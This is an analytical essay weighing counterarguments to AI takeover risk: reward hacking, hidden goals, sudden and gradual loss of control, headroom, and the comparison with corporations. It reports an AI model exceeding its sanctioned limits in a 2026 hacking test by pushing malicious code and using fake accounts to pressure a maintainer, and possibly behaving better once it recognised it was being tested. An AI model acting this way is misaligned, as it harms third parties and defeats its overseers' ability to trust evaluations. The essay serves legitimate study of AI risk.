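If only the first two outcomes were possible, the AI would pick the better one and nothing would be lost. With all three available, it picks the hacked sensors and loses 100. Yet if hacking made up one in a million training cases, it would raise the average error only from 1 to about 1.0001. A powerful optimiser looks for the outcome with the highest score, however rare it was in training, and here that outcome is the hacked sensors, whose score is wrong.

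More data wouldn't necessarily help. If human raters can't tell a good outcome from a hacked one, they will give both high marks, and a system that learned to predict their marks perfectly would still choose the hack. So *d* can mean either the average error on familiar cases or the loss when a system acts on its values without restraint. Grace's evidence is mostly about the average, and the critics' example is about the loss. Measured by the loss, *d* might be large even between two people, which would make other humans alarming too.

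### The most face-like face

A dispute over Grace's faces involved the same difference. One critic granted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask for the "faciest possible thing", the result isn't very human. Others thought this was confused. An image generator turns random numbers into a picture, and when all the numbers are zero, their most likely value, it produces a normal face.

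The critic's defenders answered that the relevant picture was the one a face detector would score highest, not the most likely one, and they expected it to look bizarre. Similarly, they argued, someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most typical one, which might be a single word repeated over and over.

In the 2023 interview, Grace said she was unsure how this was relevant. She reasoned that if the maximised picture looks wrong and the ordinary one looks right, people will presumably use the ordinary one. She accepted that it would be worrying if a system escaped human control and began maximising on its own.

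Her answer works for tasks where a good copy is enough. It is weaker where people want better-than-human results, because developers have no examples to copy and must search for whatever scores well. Another objection to the critic is that agents don't choose plans by maximising their own mental responses. A person looking for friends, for example, doesn't seek out whatever would most excite the friend-detecting part of their brain. That may be true of a finished agent, but a developer who trains a system to please human raters is still searching for whatever those raters score highly.

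Faces are also unusually easy to check. Nearly everyone can spot a bad one, but hardly anyone can judge a plan for a national economy by looking at it. Mistakes with faces also do little harm, as when Grace saw a generated face made of neon green goo. A failure rate of one in a million would be excellent for pictures, but a system that made a million important decisions a day would fail about once a day. If the failures were correctable, people could learn from them, and this would still be far better than a system that aimed at a worthless future all the time.

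### Hidden goals

Grace describes one way *d* could be huge despite excellent training. Partway through training, a system might develop its own goals, understand its situation, and act as if it had the intended goals until it was free to pursue its own. It would give the right answer to every example, so more examples wouldn't reveal its goals, which could be almost anything.

She doubted the usual story, in which the system feigns good behaviour during training to survive. Training changes the system whether or not people like what it does. To protect its goals, it would have to know which changes it preferred, which might require understanding how its own mind works. Good behaviour might end training sooner, but she wondered what would keep training from changing the system's real goals if they no longer affected what it did.

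The story also requires the system to care about keeping its goals. Gallow's results support this, since desire preservation is one of the three tendencies he found. But Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Grace took some comfort from the fact that language models in 2023 reasoned much better when they wrote their reasoning out, because she thought it would be hard for such a system to run a separate, secret train of thought. Later developments make this less comforting, because a model can reason openly and still reason badly about whom it is about to harm.

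### A model that attacked real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. The technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had been told to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

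The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. They rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, replayed it, and also asked the model directly about the limits of its task. The result is evidence against the charitable explanation that the model had its facts wrong. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and an agent with good values might attack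 someone it believed to be imaginary. But its arguments that the people were simulated were invalid. Models from other companies gave similar results.

This means that Grace's *d* should be measured separately for what a model knows about human values and for the values it acts on. Mythos 5 could often say that the attack was wrong, so the first distance was small, at least on this question, but the second was larger. The example of faces doesn't show this kind of gap, because an image generator that knows what a face looks like simply draws one.

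The model's goal in this incident was still far less bad than human extinction. The model was trying to complete its assigned task under deliberately permissive conditions, and in most of its runs it took no unsanctioned action. It behaved rather like the company.com system, which pursues an assigned objective with too little regard for anyone in the way. The incident is therefore better evidence for AI Impacts' worry about narrow objectives than for the worry that training produces arbitrary alien goals.

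Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the drop may not mean that *d* is shrinking. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, developers can measure their progress and continue. But if the models behaved better because they recognized the test, the replays are a little like the hacked sensors, and good scores are weaker evidence of how the same models would treat a real maintainer.

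## Third premise: AI systems with bad goals will take control of the future

The third premise is that if most superhuman AI systems have bad goals, they will either achieve those goals or at least take control away from humans and produce a future that nobody wants. This premise matters because a system with bad goals is harmless if it can't achieve them. AI Impacts describes a rapid way and a gradual way for this to happen, and either would be enough for the premise to hold.

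### Sudden or gradual

An AI system could take control rapidly by destroying humanity. It would do this because humans oppose its goals and could get in its way. The system might already be intelligent enough to design very powerful technologies and carry out sophisticated strategies, or it might become so through an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. AI Impacts adds that even a system only slightly more intelligent than humans might manage it if a highly destructive technology were within its reach.

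Grace finds this premise unlikely at first sight, because nothing has ever destroyed the world before. One of her critics replies that this record is weak evidence, because small groups of people may already be able to do enormous damage, and that they haven't suggests that hardly anyone competent is trying.

In the gradual route, AI systems acquire power and resources more easily than people because they are more intelligent, and over time control passes to them. No system has to be strong enough to defeat everyone. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that people who worry about losing their jobs to AI are often worrying about this process without realising it. Humans get influence by earning salaries, investing, making alliances, persuading each other and taking part in politics. She finds it implausible that AI could make humans unemployable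 while humans remained good at political strategy and persuasion. AI agents with their own agendas might win in "a trillion small familiar ways" rather than by killing everyone, which is an extreme way for an agent to get what it wants.

Unemployment and extinction can still happen separately. If AI systems cared about people in the right way, they would give them resources, and nobody would need a job to survive. An AI system might also exterminate humanity while everyone still had a job.

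How long the gradual route takes depends on growth rates. Suppose AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and humans hold 99%. If the AI systems' holdings grow by 10% a year and human holdings by 3%, the two are equal after about 70 years. After another 70, the AI systems have 99%. People might not notice much wrong at the halfway point, since their own holdings would have grown almost eightfold. With growth of 4% against 3%, reaching equal holdings takes about 475 years, which leaves a lot of time to change course. AI systems that own nothing and keep none of their earnings would not accumulate resources at any growth rate.

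In her 2022 essay, Grace thought it quite plausible that AI systems would own nothing. Nobody would need to pay them to do what training had already made them do, and their owners would receive the proceeds of their work. A system might still gain a little influence, for example by writing an advertisement that satisfies the client and also slightly promotes its own goals.

Some of her critics answer that ownership may not amount to control. Humans could legally own the whole economy and still become less and less able to get the outcomes they want, perhaps without noticing for a while. If these critics are right, the 1% in the example should refer to the share of resources that AI systems direct, which can grow even if AI systems own nothing.

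### The genius in the stone age

Grace thinks human power comes from accumulated knowledge and large-scale coordination rather than from individual intelligence. She therefore disagrees with a common introduction to AI risk, which says that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent still will dominate humans. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because he benefits from discoveries that earlier people saved up and shared, and from banks, messaging and other systems that let huge numbers of people coordinate. Even among people alive today, geniuses live much like everyone else.

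So we shouldn't expect a machine as clever as one person to achieve much more alone than Alice did. A machine twice as clever as anyone else wouldn't have technology twice as good, but it could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system that did as much as 100 of those people would add 0.1% to the workforce.

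This is a good objection to the idea that one somewhat superhuman system will quickly invent weapons beyond the reach of whole societies. It is much less reassuring about large numbers of systems. Software is easy to copy, and 100,000 copies of a capable researcher would be a workforce on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Grace accepts that many AI systems together could make great progress. Her best guess is that AI will even be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which would put it in a stronger position than the usual argument from individual intelligence implies.

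The objection still holds in part, because AI systems would depend on what society lets them do. A person's power today depends greatly on whether they have a job, a vote, an audience or the presidency. People could refuse AI systems legal rights and positions of authority. AI systems may also find some useful knowledge hard to get from the internet, because people learn it by copying colleagues or because it exists only in the layout of a factory whose owner couldn't explain it.

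### People with tools, and people with doubts

The second counterargument on the page is that AI systems will be competing with humans who have the latest technology, including other AI, rather than with unaided humans. In Grace's example, an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator.

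Grace sees three advantages that an agent might keep over a tool. There may be no equivalent tool, if training capable systems always produces agents. An agent also has access to the final goal at every step, whereas a tool has information only about its part of the job. And using an ability in your own head is smoother than using a device. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it all day in shops, while someone with a calculator mostly won't bother. But anyone will fetch the calculator for a big financial decision, so Grace suspects the gap is smallest for large, important tasks.

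A commenter on Grace's essay objected that if AI is better than a human, then two AI systems working together are better than a human and an AI, and the human becomes a "third wheel". This is right about any job where the human contributes only slower thinking, but not where the human contributes permission, money or trust.

Grace argues that a lack of trust seriously handicaps AI systems. An employer who can't tell what a system values has a reason to avoid it, even if its values are fine. The job may go to a person with tools if an AI agent would be only slightly better. One reply is that this handicap disappears once AI systems can run their own companies, because then they only need to trust each other, and many of them may be copies of the same system.

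Grace argues that a small gap between AI agents and people with tools means a slow loss of control, and that governments could offset a slow loss by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage. In the growth example, a smaller gap means 475 years instead of 70. She doesn't claim that people with tools will beat AI agents.

### How much better is it possible to be?

The third counterargument is that AI can vastly outperform humans only where there is headroom, meaning room to improve on what humans already achieve. Machines can't beat the best humans at tic-tac-toe, because people have mastered perfect play, which always secures at least a draw. Fork design also has very little headroom, because most of a fork's value is in having a handle with prongs on the end. A machine that designed forks twice as fast as people still couldn't design one twice as good. Hard tasks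 can lack headroom too. Weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than humans can.

Grace expects a lot of room for improvement where thinking time is the bottleneck, or where people use clumsy methods, such as her own habit of thinking about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water. Contests are an odd case because gains on both sides can cancel out. A better prosecutor wins more trials, but not if the defence gets an equally good AI lawyer.

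Taking control of the future is a contest, which makes the tic-tac-toe example less reassuring. An AI system only has to be reliably better at strategy than its opponents, not twice as good. Grace's critics point out that headroom in takeover would be enough for the argument, even without headroom in most tasks. They believe there is plenty of headroom in takeover but don't offer much evidence. Grace guessed in 2022 that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, though she didn't think this was obvious.

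### Elephants don't rule gnats

The sixth counterargument is that superior intelligence may not decide who gains power, because money, allies, social standing and a trustworthy reputation also help, and AI systems may not have much of these. Grace notes that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Elected politicians are somewhat, but not dramatically, more intelligent than the public, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

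A natural reply is that humans are all nearly equal in intelligence, so comparing them reveals little about what a much larger difference would do. Grace anticipates this reply by pointing to chess ratings. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart, while the gap between random moves and amateur play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range isn't obviously narrow. But as one critic noted, chess ratings depend heavily on practice. They measure skill in a particular domain, which does bring large advantages. Elected politicians, for example, may be only a little cleverer than average, but they are presumably much better at politics.

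This matters because superhuman AI would by definition be good at nearly everything, including making allies. It would campaign, sell and negotiate better than anyone alive. The objection has to rest on advantages that an AI couldn't quickly gain through skill, such as legal rights, existing wealth, and people's knowledge that they are dealing with an AI.

Grace separates two assumptions: that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later, and that whoever is more intelligent will gain control even from someone who starts with more of everything else. The gradual route depends on the second assumption, since humans start with nearly everything. Using growth rates of 10% and 3% takes that assumption for granted.

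### A threshold that moves

Several of Grace's critics think most of these objections only postpone the problem. They argue that even if the first superhuman systems cannot overpower humanity, people will keep building more capable AI to meet harder objectives, and eventually some system will be able to.

Another commenter accepted that some possible AI could take over the world of 2022, but answered that people will get better at controlling AI and can use some AI systems to keep others in check. Similarly, weapons have made each soldier vastly more powerful since 168 Spaniards began the conquest of the Inca Empire with swords, crossbows and lances. But no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because everyone else's weapons improved too. Military coups need many people to cooperate in secret, and many fail because conspirators who are already breaking promises have trouble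 trusting each other.

The critics answered that if AI improves very fast, it may outgrow society's defences before they can adapt. They added that if it improves slowly, humans may still lose control in the undramatic way described above, with AI systems that break no laws anyone notices. The commenter doubted that the transition would take less than six months, but worried that society might not adapt even with several years of clear warning. On undramatic loss of control, the commenter argued that large companies already outwit their customers now and then, and those customers are still much better off than people in the stone age. The critics replied that this could reverse once AI systems put much more effort into pursuing imperfect proxies for what humans want.

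The speed of improvement therefore matters, and Grace argues that a feedback loop alone doesn't determine it, since technology has helped improve technology for centuries without explosive growth. She is also unconvinced that small changes to a brain produce huge jumps in ability. The differences between humans and other apes may partly be in how well they communicate, in which case they are better evidence about the effects of sharing knowledge than about raw intelligence.

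One weakness of the soldiers comparison is that most soldiers don't want to seize power, whereas the third premise assumes that most superhuman AI systems have bad goals. If the guards come from the same population as the attackers, adding more guards may not help. The defence would have to rely on the minority of systems with good goals, or on tools that have no goals. Grace mentioned such tools in the Hear This Idea interview as one reason that misaligned AI might not win.

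### Why haven't corporations done it?

The seventh counterargument is that the same reasoning seems to imply that corporations are an existential risk too. Grace rewrites the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still holds. Corporations pursue goals, their official goal of profit isn't the same as human welfare, and they can do many things that no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the human race.

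Her critics reply that a corporation consists of relatively few people and can't keep increasing its abilities as AI can. Its employees also have their own aims and coordinate badly, so it doesn't really maximise profit. One critic expects AI systems to coordinate far better. Two systems with different goals might agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of them. Each would need to know its own goals and verify that the other will keep the bargain, which may be difficult if AI systems understand their own neural networks no better than people do.

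Grace had already answered this kind of reply in the essay. If corporations are safe because they are too small or too disorganised, then the argument about AI must include size and organisation among its premises. She is right, but the page does this only for the rapid route, where it mentions systems radically more capable than humanity in general. For the gradual route, it gives greater intelligence as the only reason power will flow to AI, and by that standard power should be flowing to corporations too.

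In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace suggested that corporations might be taking over and destroying humanity very slowly, and that AI would speed this up by letting them put more thinking into loopholes. A commenter on the essay pointed out that corporations are also building AI. Someone who warned 500 years ago that corporations would eventually endanger life on Earth might turn out to have been right.

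### Headroom and tools in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

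So mathematics had headroom. Grace had anticipated such a case in a footnote to her essay. If several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, then human society as a whole can't either. The first AI to solve a 10 surpasses everyone combined, even though it is only slightly better than the best human. Adding up human workers, as in the Manhattan Project example, gives the wrong answer for problems like this.

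The comparison with humans who have tools is harder to judge, because here the human did have a tool. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's observation that Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. A person who types one prompt is still a human with a tool, but we can no longer infer much from that about who is doing the thinking. Understanding has also fallen behind. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide to the proof. It was written with three AI systems and still rests on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

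Mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude, because several independent programs checked the proof. The programs worked from an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Grace's reason for preferring human workers mostly disappears when people can verify work this thoroughly, but it still applies to jobs like running a ministry, where nobody can check each step.

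Eliezer Yudkowsky finds the result much more alarming. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If so, the proof makes the rapid route more likely, even though prime numbers have nothing to do with power. It is less clear how fast AI would improve this way, because testing an idea for a better AI may mean training one, whereas a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything else to happen.

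Evidence from hacking tests is closer to an attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, but with their cyber safeguards disabled. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error provided a head start.

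Neither achievement amounts to an ability to take control of society. Neither the work on the conjecture nor the attack on the network met active resistance. Someone trying to seize power faces people who notice, change their plans, cut off the electricity and use AI of their own, and has to keep overcoming this opposition for years. There is also no equivalent of Lean for checking a plan to govern the world, so a system couldn't practise millions of times with perfect feedback. Breaking into computers could still be an important step, since a system that can steal money or copy itself onto other machines no longer depends on people to grant it resources.
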